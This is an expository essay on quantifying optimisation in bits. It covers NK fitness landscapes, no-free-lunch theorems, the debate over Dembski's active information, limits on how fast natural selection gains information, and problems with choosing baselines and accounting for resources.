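The NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed in the late 1980s, lets researchers vary how rugged a landscape is. *N* is the number of sites in a genome, and *K* is the number of other sites that influence each site's contribution to fitness. An adaptive walk on this landscape changes one site at a time, accepts only improvements, and stops at a local peak, where no single change helps.

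If the sites don't interact, there is only one peak, and the walk always reaches the best genotype. A random genome of 5 million sites has the wrong DNA letter at about three quarters of them, so the walk makes roughly 3.75 million changes. Peck and Waxman report that if every site interacts with every other, the walk stops after about ln(3*L* − 1) improvements, where *L* is the number of sites. That is about 17 improvements for 5 million sites.

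The logarithm arises for the same reason as in pure adaptive search. With maximal interaction, changing one site gives the genome a fitness unrelated to its old one, so each improvement is a random draw from the fitter genotypes. After about 17 such draws, only around 1 genotype in 15 million is still fitter, so probably none of the genome's 15 million one-step neighbours is an improvement.

With maximal interaction, every setting of the panel would have a separate random score. Each setting would have a 1 in 41 chance of being a local peak, meaning that it scores higher than all 40 of its neighbours. The panel would therefore have about 27 billion peaks, and a typical walk would stop after about four improvements.

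Most cases in between are much better than this extreme. *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) reports that if each site interacts with a fixed number of others, the length of the walk grows in proportion to the number of sites. As the genome grows, local peaks become an exponentially smaller share of all genotypes, so the walk meets them less often. The peaks where walks end are also unusually high. In *Analysis of adaptive walks on NK fitness landscapes with different interaction schemes*, Nowak and Krug (2015) found that the distribution of peaks depends strongly on which sites interact with which, not only on how many interact.

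### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search method is better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Each problem is a function that gives every candidate a score, and the theorem assumes that the sets of candidates and possible scores are both finite. It covers every algorithm that never tests the same candidate twice. The probability that at least one of the first *k* scores is 35 or more, for example, is the same for all these algorithms when averaged over all functions with equal weight. The same is true of any other event that depends only on the first *k* scores.

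If three candidates, A, B and C, can each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible scoring functions. Suppose A scores 1. Four functions remain possible. B scores 1 in two of them, and C scores 1 in two of them, so testing B next has the same chance of success as testing C.

Häggström proves the general case in the same way. Giving every function equal weight is the same as drawing each candidate's score independently at random, so knowing some scores doesn't help predict the others. He compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

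The rule against repeats is necessary because an algorithm that retries old candidates can do worse than one that doesn't. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares the rule to judging a learning program only on examples that weren't in its training data.

The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of functions. Igel and Toussaint state in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally well on average over a set if and only if its functions are equally likely and the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if rearranging the scores of any of its functions among the candidates always gives a function that is also in the set.

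Only the pass-or-fail panels meet this condition. There are 2<sup>40</sup> of them, one for each setting that could be the right one. Rearranging a panel's scores only moves the single pass to another setting, which gives another panel in the set, so no method that avoids repeats can beat any other. There are also 2<sup>40</sup> possible panels with a counting score, but rearranging a panel's scores at random almost never produces scores that count correct switches. This set isn't closed, so the theorem doesn't rule out a search that takes 144 tries.

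Igel and Toussaint add that closed sets are a negligible share of all sets of functions, and that classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that there is no such theorem for candidates described by real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

The average over all functions is a poor guide to real problems because nearly all functions are patternless. Writing down a typical function that scores each panel setting from 0 to 40 would take a table of about 740 gigabytes. Writing down a counting score takes only the 40-bit correct setting and one sentence of explanation. Scoring rules short enough for a person to write down are therefore extremely rare among all functions. But not every short rule helps the search, since the pass-or-fail rule is equally short.

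### Active information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher who advocates intelligent design, used the theorem against Darwinian evolution in his 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. As Häggström summarises the argument, the fitness landscape of living things either is or isn't a typical draw from all possible functions. If it is, natural selection does no better than blind search, which could never have produced complex animals. If it isn't, an intelligent designer must have chosen the landscape.

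Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, express the advantage of a search in bits. Let *p* be the probability that uniform random search hits the target in a given number of tries, and *q* the probability that the search in question does. Then

active information = log<sub>2</sub>(*q*/*p*).

If the random search has only one try, −log<sub>2</sub> *p* is the optimisation power of reaching the target. Active information is how much of this difficulty the better search removes.

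In one of their examples, a person has eight tries to open a five-wheel lock. Blind guessing succeeds with probability 8 in 100,000, a difficulty of 13.6 bits. If the person knows that all the digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain and the difficulty falls to 8.6 bits, so the knowledge provides 5 bits of active information. If the person is wrong about this and tries only even digits, the lock will never open. An error that lowers the chance of success without reducing it to zero makes the active information negative.

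On the 40-switch panel, 300 random tries have a 1 in 3.7 billion chance of finding the right setting, which corresponds to 31.8 bits. With a counting score, 300 single flips succeed about 99% of the time, so the active information is almost the full 31.8 bits. With pass-or-fail feedback, the same method has roughly zero active information. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so the advantage must come from the score.

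This is the best part of Dembski and Marks's case, and it applies directly to computer simulations of evolution. A programmer writes the scoring rule, which may contain most of the answer. They show that 26 tries are enough to identify a phrase of any length in a version of Dawkins's phrase program that reports which letters are right. They ask researchers to state how hard the problem is for random search and how much active information the program contains. They also conclude that evolutionary algorithms don't create new information.

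In *The Search for a Search*, Dembski and Marks (2010) ask where such assistance comes from and argue that a good search is itself hard to find. *The Famine of Forte* (2016) gives a version of this result, in which at most 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup> of all possible search strategies have *b* bits of active information or more. The average strategy succeeds with probability *p*. If more than 1 in 2<sup>*b*</sup> strategies succeeded at least 2<sup>*b*</sup> times as often as that, the average would be higher than *p*. Someone who picks a strategy blindly is therefore no more likely to find one that saves *b* bits than to hit a *b*-bit target directly. Dembski still defends this position, and the notes to Intelligent Design the Future's January podcast episode *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (2026) describe his principle as the claim that a search only redistributes existing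 information.

Häggström accepts the no-free-lunch theorem, which he calls correct but banal, and rejects both halves of Dembski's dilemma. He argues that real landscapes are clearly not typical draws from all functions, because similar DNA sequences tend to have similar fitness. In a typical draw, changing one letter of a healthy person's genome would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and nobody would be alive, because everyone is born with some mutations.

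As for the other half, he sees no reason to expect natural landscapes to come from a uniform draw. Scientists rarely find uniform distributions to be good models of physical or biological systems. Similar causes often have similar effects, and ordinary physical mechanisms can explain why. For example, many human mutations have no visible effect on fitness, which biologists explain by the fact that large parts of human DNA don't code for anything.

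He also considers the defence that a uniform average is fair because it includes the orderly landscapes too. Suppose biologists measured 1,000 pairs of neighbouring genomes and found that neighbours nearly always had similar fitness. Anyone would expect the same of the next pair, but under the uniform distribution the first 1,000 would be no evidence about it. The distribution gives orderly landscapes so little weight that no realistic amount of evidence could make them likely.

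Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, offer a physical reason for the order. Distant parts of a system usually interact only weakly, so the effects of two mutations often roughly add up. They also point out that a later theorem by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert counts as "searches" even processes that ignore fitness or seek out low fitness. Among such searches, a process that merely moves towards fitter neighbours is already very unusual, even if nobody designed it.

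They also argue, less convincingly, that an imagined organism with 1,000 DNA letters that always moves to the fittest of its 3,000 neighbours beats random choice even on a landscape with no order. After one move, it is about 3,001 times as likely as a single random draw to have found the best sequence. In English's simulations, the organism typically stopped at a peak higher than 99.98% of all sequences. But it has to evaluate 3,000 neighbours for every move. The best of 3,001 random draws has the same 3,001-fold advantage, and random search reaches the top 0.02% in about 5,000 tries. The organism therefore saves no tries on a landscape with no order, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies, and saves them on real landscapes because those are smooth.

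Both sides can therefore agree that no search algorithm has a general advantage and that success depends on how well the algorithm suits the problem. Active information measures this fit, but its value is the same whether a programmer, a designer or the laws of physics produced the fit. To infer a designer, Dembski would need to show that nature was unlikely to produce smooth landscapes, and an average over all mathematical functions can't show that. Felsenstein and English leave it to cosmologists to explain why the laws of physics are as they are. Häggström concedes that smoothness alone doesn't guarantee that natural selection can reach the high peaks, which depends on what real fitness landscapes are like.

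## How fast natural selection gains bits

Natural selection is the best-studied process that keeps good results and builds on them. It acts on a whole population, so biologists usually measure its speed in bits per generation. Their proposed upper limits range from about one bit to thousands. They disagree mostly about how sexual reproduction affects the limit and how the effects of different genes combine.

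### Halving a population

Suppose a population doubles each generation and then loses its worse half. Even if all the offspring of the fittest type survive, that type can at most double its share each generation. If it starts as 1 in 1,024 of the population, it needs at least ten generations to make up the whole population. That increase is worth ten bits, so selection gains at most one bit per generation.

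The gains stop once all the members are alike, because there are no differences left to select. Suppose 1,024 panels of 40 switches, with each switch initially set by coin toss, copy themselves exactly and lose the worse half in every round. After ten rounds, every panel is a copy of the best original, which typically has 30 switches right. Occasional copying errors would supply new variation, and if improvements kept arriving fast enough, a target of *b* bits would take about *b* rounds. Getting all 40 switches right would then take 40 rounds of 2,048 copies each, or about 82,000 tries, far more than the single-switch searcher's 144 but far fewer than the 1.1 trillion of pure random search.

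Larger families allow more selection. If each pair has 16 offspring and only two survive, one in eight survives, so selection can gain up to three bits.

### Haldane's cost

In 1957 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane asked how many deaths it takes to replace one gene variant with a better one throughout a population. *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) reconstructs his argument. In the simplest case, each organism has one copy of every gene, and the population stays at *N* adults, a fraction *p* of which carry the better variant. Non-carriers survive to reproduce at 1 − *s* times the rate of carriers.

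There are (1 − *p*)*N* non-carriers, so about *s*(1 − *p*)*N* organisms per generation die because they lack the better variant. Haldane called these selective deaths. Meanwhile, the better variant's share of the population grows by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation. Dividing the deaths by the growth gives *N*/*p* deaths per unit of growth, since *s* and 1 − *p* cancel. Adding this up from the starting frequency *p*<sub>0</sub> to 1 gives

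total selective deaths = *N* ∫ d*p*/*p* = −*N* ln *p*<sub>0</sub>.

The total number of deaths due to selection is therefore −ln *p*<sub>0</sub> times the population size, whatever the strength of selection. For a variant that starts in one organism in 10,000, it is 9.2 times the population size. The variant takes about 1,800 generations to spread with a 1% advantage, and about 180 with a 10% advantage. Stronger selection kills more organisms per generation, but over fewer generations. Half of the deaths occur before the variant has reached 1% of the population, because each unit of increase in *p* requires the most deaths when *p* is small.

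The cancellation is only approximate when *s* is large. *Natural selection and gene substitution*, by Kimura and Crow, reports a different objection from William Feller, that Haldane neglected changes in population size during the process and that the true cost may be much lower.

### The cost as information

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined the amount of genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. An organism picked at random from the original population carries the better variant with probability *p*<sub>0</sub>. Once the variant has spread to the whole population, every organism carries it. The information gained is therefore −ln *p*<sub>0</sub> nats, the same as Haldane's cost. For a variant that starts at a frequency of 1 in 10,000, this is 13.3 bits.

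The rate at which a species gains information is then proportional to its substitutional load, the fitness it loses because better variants have not yet spread through the whole population. Kimura put this load at 0.199 per generation, which corresponds to a gain of 0.29 bits. He estimated that higher animals had gained on the order of 10<sup>8</sup> bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian. At 0.29 bits per generation, that requires an average generation time of about a year and a half.

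### How much selection a population can afford

Haldane also estimated a limit on how fast selection can replace gene variants. For species with two copies of each gene, he put the typical number of deaths from selection per replacement at 20 to 30 times the population size. He assumed that most species could sustain a selection intensity of only about 10% in the long run, meaning that roughly one death in ten is due to selection. If a replacement takes 30 times the population size in such deaths, a species could replace one variant every 300 generations.

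This rate looked too slow to explain how much proteins differ between species. Kimura removed the conflict by proposing, in his neutral theory, that most of these differences had no effect on fitness and had spread by chance. Matheson and colleagues point out that researchers have more recently attributed a large share of them to adaptation, so the conflict needs another resolution.

One weakness is that Haldane measured selection against an ideal organism carrying every improved variant that was spreading at the time. If many variants are spreading at once, such an organism almost certainly doesn't exist. Warren Ewens instead compared the average organism with the best one likely to be alive, which in a population of a million is about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. With variants that each give a 1% advantage, Haldane's 10% then allows one replacement about every 20 generations.

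Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein avoided the ideal organism in another way, by counting how many offspring a population can lose without shrinking. If each adult leaves *k* offspring for selection to act on, the gap between replacements is at least −ln *p*<sub>0</sub>/ln *k* generations. For *p*<sub>0</sub> = 1 in 10,000 and *k* = 1.1, which corresponds to Haldane's 10%, the minimum gap is about 97 generations, and a higher *k* shortens it.

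Matheson and colleagues tested whether 10% is realistic, using survival data for 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small flowering plant, grown in eight environments. In every environment, selective deaths made up much more than 10% of all deaths. This undermines the assumption behind the old limit, but the experiment doesn't represent natural conditions, so it can't supply a new limit for wild plants. Matheson and colleagues also argue that no general formula for a speed limit exists, because the limit depends on whether selection acts before or after crowding reduces the population.

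### Worden's limit

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first published in 1995. He argues that if a mating pair has *N* offspring on average, a species can gain at most about log<sub>2</sub>(*N*/2) bits per generation in the long run. This is the limit for a population whose best type multiplies by *N*/2 in every round. With four offspring per pair, the limit is one bit per generation.

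Worden measures genetic information in the phenotype, which is how tightly a species clusters around particular values of its observable traits, not the number of bits in its genome. For example, a species gains one bit if it goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to all blue-eyed, or if the standard deviation of its members' weights falls from 10 kilograms to 5. All the traits share the same limit, so bits gained in the immune system leave fewer for the brain.

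The limit applies to long-run averages. If a mole's ancestors had lost their eyes because one gene switched off eye development, switching it back on could restore a complex organ within a few generations.

The limit is easy to prove for asexual species. Worden says most of his 1995 paper extends the limit to species that reproduce sexually, and concedes that this part was not mathematically rigorous.

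### MacKay's model

In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different result. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. In each generation the population doubles and the fitter half survives. If new variation comes only from mutation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If children instead mix the genes of two parents (recombination), it can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation.

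In a very large population of random 40-switch panels, the average panel has 20 switches right, and the best half average 22.5. If the survivors copy themselves exactly, ten rounds of keeping the best half leave only copies of the best 1 in 1,024 of the original panels, which average about 30 right. By rank, this is a gain of ten bits, one for each round.

Suppose each new panel takes every switch position from one of two surviving parents, chosen at random. Some of these panels combine right switches from both parents and have more right than either, so selection again has a wide range of panels to act on. After ten rounds, the average panel has about 37 switches right. A setting with 37 right is among the best 10,701, which amounts to 26.6 bits, or about 2.7 bits per round. A panel with two parents can get its switch positions from four grandparents and eight great-grandparents, all of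 which survived selection, while a copied panel has only one ancestor in each generation.

The advantage grows with genome size. If half the positions are good, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of √*G*/2. The fitter half of the population averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.4√*G* extra good positions. Selection reduces this spread and mixing restores only part of it, so later gains are slightly smaller, about 0.3√*G* while good and bad positions are still nearly equal in number. In a genome of 10<sup>8</sup> positions, that is a gain of about 3,000 good positions per generation.

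MacKay's model gains bits quickly because selection works on all the positions at the same time, even though each position changes very little in a generation. With 10<sup>8</sup> positions, the share of the population with the good version of any one position rises from 50% to about 50.004% in the first generation. Without recombination, good mutations in different families can't come together in one organism, so the families compete and most of the mutations disappear.

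In their review *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, de Vladar and Barton (2011) give the same contrast between √*n* with sex and one unit without it, where *n* is the number of genes involved. They say that the match between Haldane's cost and the information gained holds very generally for asexual populations but fails with recombination.

### Are the effects of genes additive?

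Worden rejects MacKay's result for two reasons. One is that MacKay never properly defines information, since only a privileged observer could know which positions are good. This objection is weak. In MacKay's model, the perfect genome is one of 2<sup>*G*</sup>, so reaching it is worth *G* bits by rank. A large population that starts with half its positions good gets there in about 2.5√*G* generations, an average of 0.4√*G* bits per generation. Worden's own measure gives a similar answer if each position counts as a trait, because each goes from an even mixture to a single version, as eye colour does in his example.

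Worden's more serious objection is to additive fitness. MacKay assumes that many small changes to the genome each affect fitness slightly and that these effects roughly add up. Worden replies that a protein works only if it folds correctly, and that folding depends on its whole sequence in a complicated way. Chains of chemical reactions in the cell also need every one of their enzymes, so he says fitness is at least a product of many factors, which is zero if any factor is zero.

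Making fitness a product doesn't cause a problem by itself. If each bad position multiplies fitness by 0.99, the organism with the most good positions is still the fittest, so culling the less fit half removes exactly the same organisms as in MacKay's model. The objection holds only when a factor is zero or close to it, or when a change is good in one genome and bad in another. The fitness landscape is then flat or rugged, and keeping good results helps much less.

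Worden also gives the example of a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. It can't arise all at once, so it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each adding 2%. In each stage, 1 in 16 of the population has the right traits by chance, and their descendants take about 130 generations to become half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation. Worden can't think of any way for sex to speed up the spread of these traits.

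But Worden's total of 1,300 generations assumes that the stages happen one after another, which is right if each change is useless without the one before. If the ten changes are useful independently, a species with sex can spread them all at once, in about 130 generations. Worden also claims that at MacKay's speed the organ could have evolved within one generation, but MacKay's model spreads the gain thinly over the whole genome, so no particular set of 40 positions could become fixed that quickly.

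MacKay attributed the disagreement to Worden's assumption that genes alone fix an organism's chance of having children, when that chance depends on the competition. Worden calls this objection a red herring. Competition matters in the additive model, because when the worse half is culled, each death selects against bad variants at many positions in the genome at once, and the standard for survival rises as the population improves.

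The additive model is therefore reasonable for a trait such as height, which depends on many genes with small effects, but poor for the origin of a new protein. Neither model gives a single rate for natural selection in general.

### A bound for finite populations

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't require additive fitness. They compare a population evolving under selection with the same population evolving neutrally, through chance, mutation and every other force except selection. They measure information as the KL divergence between the two distributions of possible outcomes, which is high if selection makes the population end up in states it would rarely reach otherwise.

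They define this information for the frequencies of genotypes in the population, for the genome of a randomly chosen member, and for that member's traits. The traits can't contain more information than the genome, which can't contain more than the frequencies. A limit on the information in the frequencies therefore also applies to the genome and to the observable traits that Worden cares about.

The cost of selection, *C*, measures how much fitness varies in the population. It is the KL divergence between the probability distributions over parents with and without selection. If all members are equally fit, *C* is zero. If the worse half never reproduces and members of the better half are equally likely to reproduce, *C* is one bit. When selection is weak, *C* is the variance in relative fitness divided by 2 ln 2.

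The next generation of a population of *N* comes from *N* draws of a parent, or 2*N* if every child has two parents. Each draw differs from a neutral one by *C* bits, and the KL divergences of independent draws add. So the information gained in a generation is

at most *NC* bits without sex, and at most 2*NC* bits with two selected parents per child.

The older limits of Kimura and Worden amount to *C* alone, so the new one is at least *N* times as high.

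The older limits were stricter because they came from deterministic models, in which a variant spreads only through selection. In a finite population, chance alone will eventually spread one variant to everyone, so selection only has to change the odds. A new variant in a population of 100 has a 1 in 100 chance of taking over without any selection. It is certain to take over in one generation only if its carrier is the only one to reproduce, which takes 6.6 bits of selection and yields 6.6 bits of information. Weak selection changes the odds only slightly, but it can yield up to 100 bits of information for each bit of selection.

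Stronger selection is less efficient because some of it goes into making a variant spread faster than it would by chance, which doesn't increase the final amount of information.

The new upper limit allows very fast evolution. For a sexually reproducing population with an effective size of 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that would be enough to specify 10% of the human genome. Hledík and colleagues think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was strong and therefore inefficient, and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

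### Holding on to the gains

Copying errors erode the information selection has gained, so some selection is needed just to maintain the genome. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much information selection can maintain despite these errors.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the rule "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills nearly every carrier disappears at once. One that kills one carrier in 10,000 can spread to 10,000 organisms before it causes a death. In equilibrium, each harmful mutation therefore causes about one death, however mild it is. Yudkowsky assumed that mammals get about one bit of selection per generation and make one copying error per 10<sup>8</sup> DNA letters. He concluded that selection could protect about 10<sup>8</sup> of the 3 billion letters in the human genome. At two bits per letter, this is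 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky then wrote a simulation to check the argument, in which each pair had four children and the better half of the population survived. It didn't produce the result he expected. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could maintain grew with the inverse square of the mutation rate, not the inverse. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and advised readers not to cite his calculation.

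According to a summary on the LessWrong wiki, the mistake is to overlook that one death can remove many mutations, even if each mutation causes one death. Suppose the average organism has 10,000 harmful mutations. If parents mate at random, the number varies between organisms with a standard deviation of about 100, and the half with the fewest mutations average about 80 fewer than the population as a whole. Removing the other half can therefore offset about 80 new mutations per organism each generation.

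In general, the number of mutations selection can remove grows with the square root of genome size, while the number of new mutations grows in proportion to genome size. At an error rate of 10<sup>−8</sup>, the two balance only at about 10<sup>16</sup> letters, millions of times the size of the human genome. This calculation assumes that the worse half always dies, which doesn't happen in nature. It shows that Yudkowsky's derivation was wrong, but it doesn't show that the human genome contains more than 25 megabytes of useful information.

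Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, objected in the comments that selection may choose only a few bits, which then interact with many random ones. Far more letters could then have a function than selection ever chose. Yudkowsky agreed that copying a gene and then changing the copy can create many useful letters from little selection, but replied that each of those letters still needs protection from copying errors.

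Hledík and colleagues studied the same problem with their own measure. When selection is strong, it can maintain about ln 2/μ bits per unit of cost, where μ is the mutation rate at each position. When selection on each position is weak, it can maintain up to

*N*/[μ(1 + 4*N*μ)]

bits per unit of cost.

They tested this in a simulated population of 40 organisms, each with 1,000 positions that could be good or bad. Each good position raised fitness by 1%. Children took each position from a random parent, and each position then had a 1 in 2,000 chance of mutating. The population began with random genomes, and the number of good positions rose until mutation balanced selection. From then on, the population maintained 88 bits of information using only 0.0012 bits of selection per generation. If selection on each position is strong, the formula gives less than 2 bits maintained for the same 0.0012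 bits per generation.

Each position contributed about 0.088 bits, meaning it was in its good version about 67% of the time instead of 50%. Across 1,000 positions, that makes about 670 good ones, and a random genome would almost never have that many. At this value of *C*, the limit of 2*NC* allows only about 0.1 bits per generation, so the population couldn't have gained the 88 bits quickly.

The result depends on recombination. In a larger version with 10,000 positions, the population maintained less information for the same amount of selection when each child was a copy of a single parent. Hledík and colleagues cite Chris Watkins's finding that a population without recombination can't maintain more than about ln *N*/μ bits, however much selection it undergoes. Very strong selection also did worse in their simulations, because it removed useful variants along with harmful ones.

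They haven't proved a general limit on how much information selection can maintain. For typical populations, *N*/μ is much larger than the genome, so something else must limit the information first. It could be the length of the genome, genes that lie close together and rarely separate, or interactions between genes.

### Comparing these bits with the rank formula

The biologists' measures all use logarithms or counts, but some measure something other than optimisation power. The table compares the measures for a population of 1,024 panels that ends with all 40 switches right on every panel. Each switch starts out right on half the panels in one case and on only one panel in the other. The switches vary independently, and there are no new mutations.

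| Measure | Each switch right on half the panels at the start | Each switch right on one panel at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Rank formula | 40 bits | 40 bits |
| Haldane's cost, in Kimura's reading | 40 bits | 400 bits |
| Worden, clustering of traits | 40 bits | 0.4 bits |
| MacKay, gain in good positions | 20 | 40 |
| Hledík and colleagues, difference from neutral evolution | 40 bits | 400 bits |

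The rank formula scores only the final setting, by comparing it with all possible settings. Kimura's information depends on how rare the good variants were in the population when selection began. By Worden's measure, a population gains almost no bits by going from nearly every switch wrong to every switch right, because it is almost as tightly clustered at the start as at the end.

The measure of Hledík and colleagues depends on the starting point for a different reason. Without selection or new mutations, a switch that is right on one panel in 1,024 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of eventually being right on all of them. If mutations keep occurring, the effect of the starting point gradually fades under neutral evolution, and the long-run distribution in this example is uniform. The perfect population then scores 40 bits per genome from either starting point, which matches the rank formula.

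The two measures also give similar results in their simulation. A genome with about 670 good positions out of 1,000 has roughly 90 bits by rank, which is also how Peck and Waxman measure adaptation, and 88 by KL divergence.

But KL divergence, like entropy, doesn't depend on whether the result is good. A breeder who selected just as hard for wrong switches would get the same number of bits.

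## What the number of bits depends on and what it leaves out

A perfect panel of 40 switches counts as 40 bits only if every setting was equally likely beforehand. If the factory ships panels on which each switch is already right nine times in ten, about one panel in 68 is perfect, and a perfect panel counts as only 6.1 bits.

### Choosing a baseline

The phrase PLEASE SHUT THE DOOR has 20 characters, counting spaces. Three people try to produce it by pure random search. The first picks each character at random from the 26 letters and a space. The second knows that the phrase has four words and draws each one at random from a list of 4,096 common words. Suppose the third has a program that imitates English so well that each character carries only one bit of surprise on average.

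| Baseline | Bits | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | 95 | 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> |
| Four random words from a list of 4,096 | 48 | 280 trillion |
| English-like source, one bit per character | about 20 | about a million |

None of the three uses information from failed tries. The English-like source needs fewer tries because it rarely produces gibberish. Its figure of a million tries is for an ordinary phrase. An odd phrase would take longer, and one it can never generate would never be found. The number of tries still grows exponentially with the length of the phrase, so an ordinary phrase of 40 characters would take about a trillion.

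All three scores are correct. The 95 bits measure how far the phrase is from random typing, and the 20 bits measure how much searching remains for someone who already has a good model of English. The 75-bit difference is the model's contribution, which Dembski and Marks would count as active information.

People often use their own abilities as the baseline without noticing. *Measuring Optimization Power* explains that when a solution seems obvious to people, it also seems probable, so they give it little credit, even if a chimpanzee would never find it. Yudkowsky thought in 2008 that this was why many people saw no progress in AI. Programs of the time couldn't match the solutions people find obvious, so their results seemed worth nothing or less.

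Giving every conceivable outcome equal weight can produce absurd scores. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number of others in which they break, each in a different way. Anything that prefers the laws to hold would then seem to be a superb optimiser. Its score falls close to zero if the baseline instead gives the ordinary outcome a probability of about one.

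A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* makes a similar point about compressing the human genome, which means finding a short program that prints it. Searching programs of up to ten gigabytes is probably no harder than searching those of up to one gigabyte, because a sensible searcher starts with the short ones. But if all programs are equally likely, the same result scores 72 billion bits more in the larger space. A baseline in which longer programs are much less probable avoids this.

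*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests using a reference agent as the baseline, such as one that always takes a "null action" and lets the environment run its course. Hledík and colleagues did something similar when they compared natural selection with neutral evolution. In other cases it isn't clear what doing nothing means. A chess player who makes no moves loses on time, while one who makes random legal moves sometimes wins, so the two give different baselines for the same victory.

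*Meaning & Agency* (2023), in a passage quoted in a comment on *Optimisation Measures* (2023), describes a further difficulty with constructing the baseline. Suppose a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The natural baseline is a driver who turns at random, but the visitor expects to reach the airport. To construct the baseline, the visitor has to forget the driver's skill while remembering everything else about the city. The essay suggests that any general procedure for this would probably need an "agency detector". If so, the measure can be used to check a suspected agent but not to find one.

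### Facts about the world or about beliefs

Suppose someone builds a robot that tidies rooms. They estimate that the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. The robot tidies the room and scores 11 bits.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* used this example to answer an objection from Garrett Baker and others. They objected that someone who knows exactly how a robot works isn't surprised when it succeeds, so more knowledge would make the robot less of an optimiser, and for someone who knew everything, nothing would be an optimiser. The commenter replied that the 11 bits depend on what the builder expects of a room without a robot, not on what the builder knows about the robot. If the builder became more certain that such a room would stay untidy, and lowered the probability of a tidy one to 1 in a million, the score would rise to 20 bits.

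Another participant still found it strange that optimisation power should depend on an imagined room without a robot. They saw the same problem in physics. If entropy measures our uncertainty, then ice cubes melt because we become less certain of their state, which seems wrong.

The best answer in the thread is to run a controlled experiment, which lets anyone check the baseline. The experimenter sets up the messy room and records what happens with the robot, then sets it up the same way and records what happens without the robot.

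This still leaves some choice. If the two rooms are identical in every detail and the laws of physics are deterministic, the room without a robot either always ends up tidy, which gives the robot a score of zero bits, or never does, which gives it infinitely many. A probability like 1 in 2,048 requires a range of rooms that differ in some way, for example in whether a helpful neighbour has a key. Once somebody has specified the range, the score is a fact about the world, but two people can specify different ranges. Peck and Waxman warned in 2025 about the same kind of choice in measuring a plant by its height or by the square root of its height.

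One commenter hoped to avoid probabilities by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of a state. An ice cube has a shorter description than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone believes about it. On this view, a process optimises a system when it makes the description shorter. The commenter was still working on the mathematics. One problem with the idea is that a state can have a short description and still be a poor result, such as a panel with every switch off when half should be on.

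### Power and effort

The rank formula doesn't include the number of tries, the time or the cost, so someone who tries a trillion settings and someone who makes 144 single flips both finish with 40 bits. With unlimited time, exhaustive search gets the highest possible score on every finite problem. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2011) points out that this method, or brute force, is the simplest algorithm to discover and finds exact solutions to very hard computational problems, although it is extremely inefficient.

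AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that an optimisation score belongs to a whole system, including its hardware and the time it has. He was replying to a comment on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), in which he had asked whether anyone had an agreed and fully rigorous measure. The commenter had said Yudkowsky's measure was of little use because it gave the highest score to a "brain-dead algorithm". On Armstrong's view, if an AI's owners will destroy it in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search that doesn't finish, it scores nothing.

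A score of zero is too low if the AI can return its best candidate so far. On the panel, the best of a million random tries typically gets 35 switches right, which is worth 20.5 bits. But Armstrong's main point is sound. The commenter largely accepted it, adding that someone has to state the time limit, because exhaustive search gets a different score in ten minutes than in ten years. Armstrong agreed that an algorithm has a score only when paired with a system that runs it.

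Yudkowsky published *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008) the day after he published the measure. According to a later summary, he argued there that to speak of intelligence, we must divide optimisation power by the resources needed, or by the amount of optimisation that went into building the system.

On the panel, flipping single switches gets 0.28 bits per try on the way to a perfect setting, and pure random search gets about 36 trillionths of a bit. Bits per try only makes sense as a measure for a fixed target. If the goal is just 25 correct switches, pure random search also gets about 0.28 bits per try, and single flips get 0.34. Setting the panel by coin toss once and then stopping averages 1.25 bits for one try, more than either search, so dividing bits by tries without fixing the target favours stopping early.

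Counting earlier optimisation is harder still. Yudkowsky notes that programmers built the chess computer Deep Blue once, but it has to search for good moves again in every game. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes a machine that always solves a puzzle with eight positions. It scores 3 bits the first time and 3 more the second, so its total doubles even though it hasn't become any stronger. The commenter suggests using "power" only for the average score per puzzle and calling the total the pressure the machine has exerted.

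A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky's next post, argues that dividing optimisation power by the resources used is useful only for intermediate goals. Money saved on the way to one goal can serve another, but an agent that has achieved everything it wants has no use for what is left. This is a good reason for the agent not to care about the ratio, but an onlooker may still want to use it to predict which of two agents would do more with the same budget.

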